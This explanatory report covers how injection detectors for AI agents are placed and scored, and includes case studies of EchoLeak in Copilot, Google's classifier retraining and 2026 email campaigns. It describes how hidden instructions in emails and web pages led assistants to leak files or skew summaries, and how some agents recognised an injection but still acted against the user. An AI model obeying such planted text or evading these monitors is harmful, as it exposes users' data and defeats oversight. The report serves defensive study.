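# Detecting hidden instructions and manipulated behaviour in AI assistants

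## Hidden instructions, where a monitor sits, and how it is scored

An AI agent is an assistant, built on a large language model, that can use tools to read and send email, open web pages, search files or run code for its user. Much of the text it reads comes from strangers. An indirect prompt injection is text that someone places in such material to make the agent do something its user did not request, such as forwarding private files to an outside address. Lecture slides from UT Austin cite EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability through which a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant give away files. Companies and academic groups have built automated monitors to catch injections or the unusual behaviour that follows when one works.

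### One string of text

A language model takes in a single string of tokens, which are word fragments. When a user asks for a summary of a web page, the application joins the page's text to the request and passes the combined string to the model (Microsoft, 2025). The same string also contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), earlier messages and anything the agent's tools have returned. The model then predicts the tokens that follow, one at a time.

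Developers put tags around each stretch of text to mark it as system prompt, user message or tool output, and they train the model to give some tags more authority than others. But the tags are also tokens in the sequence, and the model's deference to them is a learned tendency that no mechanism enforces. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how models internally represent the source of a passage and found that the passage's style can affect this representation more than its tag does.

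Security engineers often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack where someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries fix SQL injection by sending the command and the form's contents separately, so the database can never run the contents as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix, because nothing inside them corresponds to "data" or "instruction". He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that an outsider can manipulate into using privileges the outsider lacks.

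*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect protection against hidden instructions is impossible in a model that maps instructions and data into one vector space without enforcing a separation between them. The proof doesn't cover architectures that do enforce a separation, and it is consistent with a model that fails only once in a million attempts. For current systems, the practical position is that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful engineering but don't make a hard security boundary (*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

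### What counts as an injection

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits how an application joins untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. In direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types text meant to override the developer's rules. In indirect injection ("injection" for short), a third party writes the text without needing to use the application, and the user is often the victim. The payload is the part of an injection that states what the attacker wants done.

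Unlike conventional malware, an injection need not contain any code. Malware scanners look for known fragments of malicious programs or for suspicious behaviour when a program runs, but an injection can be two polite sentences in a text file. *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 account by Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives the example of a README, the introductory text file in a software project, which can pass malware checks and still carry hostile instructions to the agent.

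Hidden instructions can also cause harm without running code. In March 2026 Microsoft described a scenario in which a finance analyst asks an AI tool to summarise a news article and hidden text biases the summary. The tool runs no program and sends no data anywhere, but the analyst gets a misleading summary that looks trustworthy.

It also matters whether an injection works, because agents read many injections and still carry on with the user's task. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) treats the presence of an injection and its success as distinct events, and a monitor that is good at detecting one can be mediocre at detecting the other.

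### Channels, and text that people cannot see

A channel is a route by which text reaches or leaves an agent. Email is one, and anyone with the address can write to it. Web pages, shared files and tool outputs are others. A tool output is whatever a tool returns to the agent, such as an email body, a calendar record or a search result. Microsoft also includes images, audio and video for models that accept them.

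Messages between assistants are a less familiar channel for hidden instructions. An agent may hand part of a job to a second agent and read its report. Anthropic points out that this can be a safeguard, because the second agent can pass on structured facts instead of raw web text. It can also increase the risk if the main agent trusts the report more than it would trust a web page, because an injection that has compromised the second agent then reaches the main agent with more authority.

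An agent's outgoing channels matter as much as its incoming ones. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack as needing both a source (a way to influence the agent) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). An agent that can read anything but can't send data out has few sinks, even though it has many sources.

Text can be invisible to a person but readable by software. A person sees a web page as the browser draws it, while a text extractor, the program that prepares the page for the model, takes the words from the underlying file and ignores the styling that determines whether they appear on screen. Other kinds of file also have parts that a normal display leaves out.

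Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, tested his agents on a mock council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI readers, five of them invisible to a human visitor. Four instructions, including three of the invisible ones, reached the model as ordinary page text. The agents reported all four as untrusted and obeyed none. The test was small and used one home system, but it shows that what a person sees on a page reveals little about what the model receives. It also shows that concealment is an unreliable clue, since one of the four instructions was in plain view.

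### Ordinary instructions

The central difficulty for every monitor is that legitimate emails and documents are full of instructions, so a detector that flagged every instruction would flag most office work. For example, a colleague asks for the signed contract by Friday, a software manual lists commands to run, and an invoice includes payment instructions.

Searching for suspicious phrases has limited value because, as David C warns, an attacker can rephrase without limit. OpenAI reports that the most effective real-world injections now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible requests. In 2025, outside researchers sent the company an injection that read like routine office correspondence, and it worked in half of the tests that used one particular user request. OpenAI thinks that detecting such attacks by filtering incoming text is much like detecting a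 lie, often without the necessary context.

Even text written for AI readers can be harmless. Saxton found two real sources that addressed AI readers directly. One was a vendor's technical documentation, which told any AI to fetch an index file first. Whether an instruction is an injection depends mostly on who wrote it and how it relates to what the user wanted, and the wording may not reveal either.

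### Four places for a monitor

A monitor is any automated check on what an agent reads, computes or does. A monitor that looks for injections is a detector.

**Incoming text.** The most common place for a detector is in front of the agent, where it screens each email or tool output before the agent reads it. The detector may be a text classifier, which is a small model trained to score text as injected or harmless, as in Microsoft's commercial Prompt Shields, or an LLM judge, which is a general language model prompted to assess whether the text is suspicious. Screening at this point can stop an injection before it has any effect, and it works with any agent, including one whose internals the operator cannot inspect. But a detector that receives only the text cannot compare it with the user's request, and no detector at this point can take into account what the agent does later.

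**Internal state.** While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a hidden state, a list of numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on those numbers. Other methods use the model's attention, which governs how heavily it draws on each earlier part of the sequence. The model has already processed the user's request and the stranger's text together, so these signals can reflect how the text is affecting this agent on this task. However, only someone who runs the model can read its internals, which in practice means its developer or an operator using a model with downloadable weights. A signal may also reveal an injection without indicating how the model will respond. Gupta and Tembey cite an earlier experiment on a small model, Qwen3-8B, covering 634 turns in which a probe had correctly flagged an injection. In 47% of those turns, the model explicitly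 recognised the risk and still took an action that did not defend the user.

**Proposed actions.** A monitor can also check an action just before the agent takes it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes two checks in the company's coding agent. One screens incoming tool outputs and adds a warning to anything suspicious, and the other is a classifier that approves or blocks actions. This action classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the tool outputs and the agent's own explanations so that a stranger's text cannot reach the classifier and the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. The classifier can block an attempt to post passwords to an outside site without identifying the file that prompted it.

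Anthropic acknowledges a drawback of this design. If the agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. A monitor in this position also cannot stop a slanted summary, because there is no action to block. And it can miss an attack if the attacker persuades the user to paste in the hostile instructions, because the action then matches the user's request exactly. When Anthropic tested this attack on an employee in February 2026, Claude completed the data theft in 24 of 25 runs.

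**Outputs and logs.** A monitor can also check the agent's finished answers and the record of what it did. Checking answers is the natural way to catch a slanted summary, but the checker needs the source document for comparison. Logs cover whole sessions and let an investigator connect events that looked harmless one at a time. David C recommends recording the model's full input and output along with its tool use, and responding to failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries. But logs record an action only after it has happened, and Anthropic notes that after a successful injection they may show only an authorised call that went through. Unless the operator also kept the text the agent had read, there may be no evidence of the injection.

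Operators can place monitors at more than one position. To get past both checks in auto mode, an injection must go undetected when it enters, then produce an action that the second check, a classifier that never receives the injected text, judges safe and wanted. If each check independently missed 10% of attacks, only 1% would pass both. Independence is a strong assumption, though, and NIST cautions that language-model detectors may share failures with the models they monitor.

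### Training and containment

Detection adds an observer without changing the agent. Developers also train agents to resist injections, and they limit what an agent can access. These three approaches fail in different ways, though people often group them under "defence".

Anthropic trains Claude by exposing it to injections in simulated web content and rewarding it for refusing to comply. Results have improved quickly. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker knows which defence is in place and adjusts to it. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for the later Opus 5 in a Gray Swan test, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. It also reports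 that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios.

In July 2026 the testing firm Trajectory Labs, working for Anthropic, made 720 attack attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. The security commentator Simon Willison quotes the result and writes that he "would love to believe" the problem is solved. Auto mode has built-in monitors, so the result reflects both training and detection. The attempts came from only 72 scenarios, so they are weaker evidence than 720 independent attacks would be.

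Detectors are useful even when a model is very resistant to injections. If the model ignores an injection without reporting it, the user is protected, but the operator doesn't learn about the attack.

Containment means using software outside the model to limit what it can do. On Saxton's system, once an agent's session has read a web page, a separate program refuses any tool call in that session that would write, send or run something. David C passes on a similar general rule that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Microsoft calls defences like these deterministic, because they guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does. Its own detectors are probabilistic, meaning that they make an attack less likely to succeed.

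The guarantee covers only what the rule blocks. Anthropic restricted one of its agents to a list of approved internet addresses, but an outside researcher showed that planted instructions could still get files out through one of those addresses. Strict rules also limit what agents can do. An email assistant that may never send anything after reading a stranger's message is safe but not very useful. Detection matters most in such cases, where the agent has to read untrusted text and still be able to act.

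### How to score a detector

A detector typically gives each item a score and flags the item if its score is above a threshold that the operator chooses. The true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of injections that the detector flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that it flags. Some papers report the false-negative rate, which is one minus the TPR. Lowering the threshold catches more injections but also flags more harmless items.

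Anthropic's action classifier shows the trade-off between false alarms and misses, although its figures cover dangerous actions in general. A fast first stage, told to err on the side of blocking, wrongly stopped 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones and missed 1.8% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. Adding a second stage, which reasons at more length about the actions the first flagged, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 5.7%. On 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, misses rose from 6.6% to 17%.

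To compare detectors without settling on a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR. It equals the chance that a random injected item scores higher than a random harmless one:

AUROC = P(score of injected item > score of harmless item)

Guessing gives a score of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Gupta and Tembey tested five internal-state methods on two open-weight models, with 2,000 attacks per model and 1,000 harmless prompts. The overall scores ranged from 0.683 to 0.935.

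The overall AUROC obscured large differences between successful and failed attacks. On the model Qwen3.6, an attention-based method scored 0.949 on attacks that succeeded and 0.691 on those that failed. PIShield, a linear probe trained to recognise injected prompts, scored 0.637 on successful attacks and 0.898 on failed ones. An AUROC is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the testers counted as a positive.

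A TPR, likewise, is always measured on a particular collection of attacks. NIST observes that new defences often appear very powerful but then prove weak against attacks their designers had not foreseen. It recommends that designers first try to break their own defences.

What none of these measures includes is the base rate, the share of all screened items that really are injections. Suppose an organisation screens 1,000,000 tool outputs and 1,000 of them contain injections, a base rate of 0.1%. (The figure is only for illustration; researchers have scanned the public web to see how common injections are there.) A detector with a TPR of 95% catches 950 of them. What happens to the other 999,000 items depends on the FPR:

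| | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Injections caught | 950 | 950 |
| Harmless items flagged | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 8.7% | 48.7% |

With an FPR of 1%, which sounds respectable, more than nine alarms in ten are false. In general, writing b for the base rate:

share of alarms that are real = (TPR × b) / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b))

When b is small, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on the FPR. Raising the TPR from 95% to 100% would increase that share only from 8.7% to 9.1%. For nine alarms in ten to be real, the detector could raise at most about one false alarm per 9,500 harmless items. Few tests can measure a rate that low. A detector that raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless items might still have a true FPR of 0.3%, which would mean roughly 3,000 false alarms in the example. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a low enough FPR either, because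 it averages over every threshold, including many that no operator could accept.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another way, so a mistaken block usually leads to one retry. A mail filter that quarantined every message it flagged would, at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, hold back one in every hundred legitimate messages.

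## Email assistants in production: EchoLeak and Google's retraining cycle

Hidden instructions are hard to detect in email because anyone can send a message and many legitimate messages contain requests. Two widely used email assistants show how defences cope with these conditions. Researchers found a serious flaw in Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and Google has described how it keeps the defences around Gemini up to date.

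### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. When an employee asks it a question, it searches the emails and files the employee has permission to open and adds relevant ones to the model's prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. This lets Copilot answer questions about the company's business, but it can also put a stranger's email in the same prompt as the company's confidential documents.

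In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security firm Aim Security, found that a single email could make Copilot send internal data to an outsider's server. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. The attack was "zero-click", meaning that the victim didn't have to click on anything. It did require the victim to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, but this could happen in normal use.

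According to *EchoLeak*, Aim Labs' own summary, the attack could have leaked anything in Copilot's context, including the whole chat history, any files Copilot had fetched, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

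Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, a case study from George Washington University, identify three defences that Copilot had at the time:

- An injection classifier screened incoming content. Reddy and Gujral call it the XPIA classifier, after Microsoft's abbreviation for "cross/indirect prompt injection attack".
- Link redaction removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers before the user saw them.
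- Browser content rules, known as a Content Security Policy, limited the sites from which Copilot's window could load images and other material.

All three failed. TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* notes that the email contained no phishing links or malware attachments, so the organisation's ordinary mail security was unlikely to help either.

Of the three defences, only the classifier had to distinguish an instruction aimed at Copilot from the ordinary instructions in office mail. Link redaction and content rules restrict where data can go, so they work the same way whatever an email asks for. They were meant to stop data theft if the classifier missed an email, and they did make the attack harder. If only the classifier and link redaction had failed, the attacker would still have needed the user to click a link.

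Aim's researchers could work on one defence at a time and keep each bypass once they had found it. Reddy and Gujral's timeline puts all of this work in January 2025. Against an attacker who can work this way, another layer adds work but doesn't multiply the chance of success by that layer's miss rate. Multiplying the three miss rates together, which would make a failure of all three defences look very unlikely, suits attackers who send one message without testing it first.

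The classifier's failure rate can't be estimated from EchoLeak, which is one success by skilled researchers, because there is no public count of the attacks that the classifier stopped over the same period. (A public contest, covered later, provides measurements for a Microsoft text classifier.) Reddy and Gujral worked entirely from published material and did not reproduce the attack. They acknowledge that some of their conclusions about Microsoft's private filters are inferences.

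### What Microsoft changed

Aim Labs reported the flaw privately to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft began fixing it in the spring and deployed a full fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. It published an advisory on 11 June. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft had updated its products and was adding "defense-in-depth measures", but did not say what they were.

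Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips certain links and images from external content, and that the patches reportedly added options to stop it from using external messages in some contexts. According to Aim Labs, organisations can also configure Copilot to ignore external emails altogether. This removes the risk from those emails, but it also prevents Copilot from summarising legitimate ones, such as a customer's complaint.

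No one has reported any real-world use of EchoLeak. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Copilot's default configuration left most organisations at risk, but that there was no evidence of attacks on customers. In the GCVE (2025) vulnerability record, an assessment dated 14 June 2025 by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists exploitation as "none". This evidence depends heavily on Microsoft, which runs the service and is best placed to search its records. Still, the flaw was fixed before the public learned of it, so criminals had no published account to copy while the attack still worked.

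In July 2025 Microsoft set out its general approach to injections. It describes guaranteed, or deterministic, detection as an open research problem, so its systems have to keep customers safe even when some injections succeed.

An administrator can limit what Copilot reads by labelling sensitive files and preventing Copilot from summarising them. Microsoft also blocks known routes for sending data out, and when someone reports a new route, its engineers look for variants of it. Some actions require the user's consent. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve the text and send it.

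The classifier is still useful in this arrangement, partly for the information it provides. When Prompt Shields, the classifier that Microsoft offers to other developers, flags a prompt, the application has to block it or take some other defensive action. The alert can also go to a portal where a security team compares it with other incidents. If the same suspicious email turns up in forty inboxes, it is probably part of a campaign, even though a single copy might mean little.

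Reddy and Gujral mainly recommend separating content by source. Copilot would answer from internal sources by default and include outside material only when the user explicitly asked for it. They argue that EchoLeak would fail by design if emails from unknown senders never contributed to answers about internal projects. Such a rule is attractive because it depends on who wrote a message, which a mail system can often establish, rather than on whether a sentence in it is a disguised command. It would give less protection to a user who asked for a summary of the malicious email itself.

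Reddy and Gujral also suggest wrapping outside text in tags and telling the model not to obey anything inside them, and say this hard separation could have blocked EchoLeak. That seems too optimistic, since tags don't reliably stop models from following the instructions inside them. Microsoft describes Spotlighting, its own method of marking outside text, as probabilistic. Reddy and Gujral's table of which measures would stop which part of the attack is also theoretical.

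Preventing data leaks doesn't protect the user from misleading answers. In March 2026, Underhill reported in *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* that researchers at the security firm Permiso could still manipulate Copilot's summaries through text in an email. The summaries could include deceptive security alerts, which a reader might trust because they appeared in Copilot's window.

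### How Google keeps its defences current

Attackers change what they write, so a classifier trained on last year's injections can become less effective. A company that uses one in production needs a way to find new attacks and add them to the training data. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google does this for Workspace, the suite that includes Gmail and Docs, and for the Gemini assistant built into it.

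Google looks for new attacks in four places:

- Teams of human testers, or red teams, simulate attacks on realistic user profiles.
- Automated systems generate payloads, try them and revise them, which covers far more cases than people could test by hand.
- Outside researchers report flaws through a paid rewards programme. Google also invites some of them to live events where they attack features before release.
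- Staff follow publicly disclosed attacks in blogs, press releases and social media, and try to reproduce them.

EchoLeak would have come from the last source as far as Google was concerned, since outsiders found it in a competitor's product.

Google adds every new attack to a central catalogue. Staff first reproduce the attack to confirm that it works and check that it isn't a duplicate. They then record the technique and the kind of harm it could cause, and assign it to the people responsible for fixing it.

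A classifier trained on one example of an attack might learn its wording and miss the same attack when it is rephrased. Google therefore uses a tool called Simula to generate synthetic variants of each catalogued attack. It trains on these variants and also uses them to update the test set for measuring its defences.

Google then retrains the classifier on part of the synthetic data and keeps the rest as a validation set, so that it can test the classifier on examples that were not in its training. If variants of the same attack are in both sets, a high score might only show that the classifier recognises examples similar to those it was trained on. A stricter test would hold back every variant of some attacks. Gavish does not say which method Google uses.

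Google also has defences that are language models instructed to look for attacks. Engineers update these by rewriting the instructions rather than retraining the model, then measure whether the new version does better on the synthetic examples. Google also uses the data to train Gemini itself to ignore injected commands, which it calls model hardening.

Finally, Google simulates attacks on Gmail, Docs and other Workspace applications, running the whole test once with a given defence switched on and once with it off. This measures something different from a detector's recall. Suppose that, out of 1,000 simulated attacks, 90 succeed with the classifier off and 60 succeed with it on. The classifier has prevented 30 successful attacks. It might flag 900 of the 1,000 when tested alone, but in most of those cases Gemini would have ignored the injection or another defence would have stopped it.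 (These numbers are only for illustration.)

The comparison can understate the value of defences that overlap. If two defences stop mostly the same attacks, switching off either one changes little, so each appears nearly useless, even though switching off both could let many attacks through. Google would also have to test defences in combination to find this out, but Gavish describes only the comparison with a single defence switched off.

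#### Why fixed rules come first

The attack may still work while Google generates variants, retrains a classifier and tests it. In the meantime, Google uses fixed rules, which include asking the user to confirm an action, cleaning up suspicious links and applying policies on tool chaining. These policies presumably restrict which tools the assistant may use one after another. A central policy engine holds the settings for the rules, so engineers can change Google's response to an attack without changing any model.

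For an urgent threat, Google can add what Gavish calls a "point fix", such as a rule that blocks text matching a particular pattern. The rule is quick to write and its effect is easy to predict, but it is narrow, and an attacker who learns of it can try different wording. Retraining the classifier takes longer but is more likely to catch the variants. Rules that govern actions stay effective longer than rules that match text, because a confirmation step before a payment works the same way however the attacker phrases the request.

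#### The figures Google leaves out

The only measurement Gavish gives is that the new workflow increased synthetic data generation by 75%. That figure describes how much test and training material Google produces, not how many attacks its defences stop. Gavish writes that model hardening has reduced the success rate of attacks without making Gemini less efficient at routine work, but gives no success rate from before or after the hardening.

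Google also doesn't say what share of injections its classifiers catch, what share of harmless messages they flag or how long retraining takes. It may have good reason to keep some of this private, since publishing the miss rate for each type of attack would help attackers choose among them. That argument is weaker for the false-positive rate. Without that rate, outsiders can't tell whether the classifiers handle ordinary instructions well or flag a lot of legitimate mail.

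Gavish also describes four sources of new injections and a tool for multiplying them, but no comparable supply of difficult legitimate emails, such as a manager's list of urgent tasks or a supplier's new bank details. Google may well collect such emails without mentioning them in its published account. A classifier trained on ever more attacks, without enough of these emails for contrast, could learn to treat instructions in general as suspicious.

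### The email campaigns of October 2026

EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, and most of the attacks in Google's account also come from people testing defences. Criminals also send injections by email, but until recently they mostly targeted AI security tools rather than assistants. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, wrote in June that almost all the injections they were seeing in real mail tried to persuade such tools that a malicious message was harmless. Both work for Sublime Security, which sells email protection.

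Such attacks are a problem for any detector that is itself a language model, because it has to read the attacker's text to assess it. They also make industry reports harder to compare. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* uses "indirect" for attacks on security filters and "direct" for attacks on assistants, which is not how NIST uses the terms.

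In its *Threat Spotlight* (2025), Barracuda, another email security company, had already described malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails. In October 2026, Barracuda and Sublime each reported a campaign that combined a conventional fraud aimed at a person with a hidden instruction for an assistant.

#### Barracuda's phishing campaign

Barracuda published its findings on 7 October. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the sample looked like internal correspondence. The sender's and recipient's addresses were the same, and the message came from a public-sector domain and had a trusted spam score. These features helped it past filters that rely on a sender's reputation.

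The visible part of the email offered a password-protected attachment and supplied the password. Barracuda says such attachments create a blind spot for conventional email security, and opening this one would have led to stolen credentials or malware. The hidden part could make an AI assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent when summarising the inbox, giving the attacker a second chance to reach recipients who had overlooked it.

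Mascellino explains why the email passed the filters but not which signal led Barracuda to it. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was. The company recommends removing hidden elements before an email reaches an AI system, looking for language meant to override an assistant's instructions, and checking the assistant's output. Because it expects no single control to stop every variation, it also recommends that a person approve payments and changes to suppliers' details.

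#### Sublime's invoice fraud

More is public about how Sublime detected the campaign it observed on 22 October and reported four days later. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes it in detail. The emails impersonated a North American cybersecurity company and contained invoices for about $88,000. They went mostly to financial controllers, appeared to involve the target company's own founders or chief executive, and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. The attackers also invented earlier messages in the thread.

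The hidden instruction was to take a routine step in handling an invoice, rather than to steal data or make a payment. That step could bring the fraudulent invoice closer to the people who pay bills. An honest colleague might make the same request, so a detector that examines only the request has very little evidence of fraud.

Sublime's system had other evidence. Trent lists these signals:

| What the signal concerned | What Sublime's system found |
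|---|---|
| The hidden text | Instructions that a human reader would not see |
| The hidden text | Characters that mail programs do not display |
| The visible fraud | A suspicious financial request from an untrusted sender |
| The visible fraud | Signs of executive impersonation from a first-time sender |
| The visible fraud | A fabricated conversation |

An automated analyst then reviewed the matches and labelled them as prompt injection. Three of the five signals are typical of ordinary invoice fraud and would have been present without any injection. Sublime Security describes catching an earlier attack on security filters in much the same way, through brand impersonation, urgent language, suspicious links and a first-time sender. So far, attackers have made detection easier by attaching their injections to frauds that mail filters already detect. An injection in an otherwise unremarkable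 email would lack those signals.

Sublime checks the message before it reaches an agent, so the same check can protect whatever assistant the company uses. This matters because the several models Sublime tested handled the message differently. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and others recognised the injection and recommended reporting the email. Trent gives no numbers for each response and describes no case in which an agent acted on the instruction. He thinks attacks on inbox agents are at an experimental stage.

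#### Hidden text that isn't an instruction

Concealment looks like the most useful of these signals because an honest colleague has little reason to write a request in invisible characters, but it doesn't reliably indicate an injection. Microsoft (2026) reported in September that its security team had searched email for invisible characters that can carry instructions to an AI system and found ordinary phishing. The senders were using the characters to disguise words from spam filters, and the text contained no message for an assistant.

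The News International's *Microsoft finds phishers using AI prompt-injection trick* (2026) reports that matches rose from about 21,000 messages on 8 February to more than 1.3 million the next day. Hidden text in normal characters can also be misleading. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) reports Barracuda's finding that more than a million phishing emails contained hidden harmless text meant to make them look benign to filters.

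The confusion does little damage in a mail filter, because phishing emails should be stopped whether or not they contain an injection. It matters more to anyone counting attacks on assistants or collecting examples of them. A company that labelled all 1.3 million messages as injections would greatly overestimate the threat to its assistant, and a classifier trained on those labels would learn to recognise disguised spam rather than injections.

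## Fifteen text classifiers tested on what agents read

Microsoft and Google keep the details of their injection classifiers private, but Meta, several security firms and some academic groups publish detectors that anyone can download. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, October 2026) tested fifteen of these detectors on the kind of text that an agent's tools return. Some flagged a large share of outputs that contained no instructions. Others caught nearly every injection in one benchmark and almost none in another. These failures stem largely from how developers build the classifiers.

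### How a text classifier is built

A text classifier learns from examples that someone has labelled as injected or harmless. To train an open detector, Li and Liu (2024) assembled 61,089 harmless examples and 15,666 injections, nearly all from 20 public datasets (*InjecGuard*). The detector was later renamed PIGuard because of licensing issues, according to its model card (*PIGuard*).

Developers rarely train the classifier from nothing. They take a small pretrained encoder, a language model that reads a whole passage at once and turns it into a list of numbers instead of continuing the text. PIGuard uses DeBERTa, an encoder that Microsoft released openly. The developers add an output layer that produces two raw numbers, one for "harmless" and one for "injected", and a standard formula turns these into a score between 0 and 1:

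score = exp(z_injected) / (exp(z_injected) + exp(z_harmless))

Fine-tuning then adjusts the encoder and the output layer so that injections score high and harmless texts score low. The usual measure of error, cross-entropy, is −log(score) for an injection and −log(1 − score) for a harmless text. An injection that scores 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the error, while one that scores 0.1 adds 2.3, so confident mistakes have the most influence. Li and Liu trained on all their examples three times, in batches of 32.

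The classifier learns whatever features separate the two sets of examples, because the procedure doesn't define what an injection is. These features can include vocabulary, layout or the type of source document.

After training, the operator needs a threshold, and most detectors default to 0.5. In Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation, a short greeting scores 0.001 and a blunt attempt to override the model's instructions scores 1.000. Any threshold would separate those two, so the choice matters only for less obvious text.

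Many of these encoders accept only 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words. Meta recommends splitting anything longer into segments and scanning them in parallel. When Liu tested Meta's models, he gave each long input the score of its highest-scoring segment. With splitting, a classifier can catch an injection near the end of a document, but each additional segment could also trigger a false alarm. If each segment had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a ten-segment document would have a 9.6% chance. Cutting the input off at 512 tokens instead leaves the rest unchecked.

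Developers accept these limits because small encoders need little computing power. According to its model card, Meta's first detector, *Prompt Guard 86M*, is suitable for screening every call to a language model and can run without a GPU. In Li and Liu's tests, PIGuard took about 15 milliseconds per item, while GPT-4o, prompted to do the same job, took almost eight seconds.

### Prompt Guard 2 and LlamaFirewall

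In April 2025 Meta released LlamaFirewall, an open-source set of monitors for agents. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, write that Meta uses it in production. Its text classifier is Prompt Guard 2, which comes in two sizes, 86M and 22M, after the approximate number of parameters in millions. (The larger figure leaves out a vocabulary table that adds 192 million.)

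The first Prompt Guard had a separate "injection" label for text that might cause a model to follow unintended instructions. Meta dropped that label from version 2 because, according to *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the objective proved "too broad to be useful". The new version labels a text malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the attempt is harmful or likely to work. This definition is much easier to apply, but it excludes any injection that makes an ordinary-sounding request.

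LlamaFirewall uses an LLM judge called AlignmentCheck to compare the agent's reasoning and actions with the user's goal. Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* lists AlignmentCheck as the only scanner that covers attacks on an agent's goal that lack the usual override phrasing. If Prompt Guard 2 flags a web page, the system drops the page before the agent reads it. If Prompt Guard 2 misses the injection, AlignmentCheck can still stop the agent when its behaviour changes. A third component, CodeShield, checks agent-written code for known security flaws.

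Meta tested the system on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks with planted injections. *Cybersecurity for Agents* reports that attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time with no protection, 3.3% with Prompt Guard 2 and 1.7% with the whole system. On a private dataset, AlignmentCheck, which Chennabasappa and colleagues call experimental, caught 83% of attacks with a false positive rate of 2.5%. That rate is high for a monitor that runs throughout an agent's work.

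Meta also changed how it trains Prompt Guard. Besides cross-entropy, it uses a modified version of a quantity called energy, which in its standard form is

energy = −log(exp(z_injected) + exp(z_harmless))

Energy becomes strongly negative when either raw number is very large. Meta adds a penalty when a harmless training example produces strongly negative energy, which discourages the classifier from fitting the harmless examples too closely. This should help the classifier handle harmless text unlike anything in the training set.

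On Meta's private test, the share of attacks caught at an FPR of 1% rose from 21.2% for the first version to 97.5% for the 86M model. AUROC rose only from 0.987 to 0.998, so the two models look nearly equal on that measure alone. In an outside test, *PromptShield* (2025) found that the first version caught 22.8% of attacks at its default threshold and flagged about 3% of harmless use.

Meta sensibly built its private test from datasets that it had not used in training. But the test covers direct attacks, which a user types, so it doesn't measure how well Prompt Guard 2 finds instructions in an email or a tool output. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested Prompt Guard 2 on indirect injections and found that it caught 37.3% of them, with an FPR of 0.4%.

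### Over-defence

A classifier may learn that certain words are common in attacks and flag any text that contains them. Li and Liu call this over-defence. In one of their examples, a programmer asks whether it is safe to ignore a warning in some code. ProtectAI v2, a widely used open detector, classified the question as an injection. Its attention (the weight it gave to each word) was concentrated on "ignore".

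To measure the problem, Li and Liu built a test set called NotInject:

1. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless prompts, and picked out words that ranked much higher in the attacks.
2. GPT-4o-mini and then three people with security expertise removed words that had no real connection to attacks, leaving 113.
3. GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 harmless sentences, a third of them with one trigger word, a third with two and a third with three. Reviewers checked that none contained an injection.

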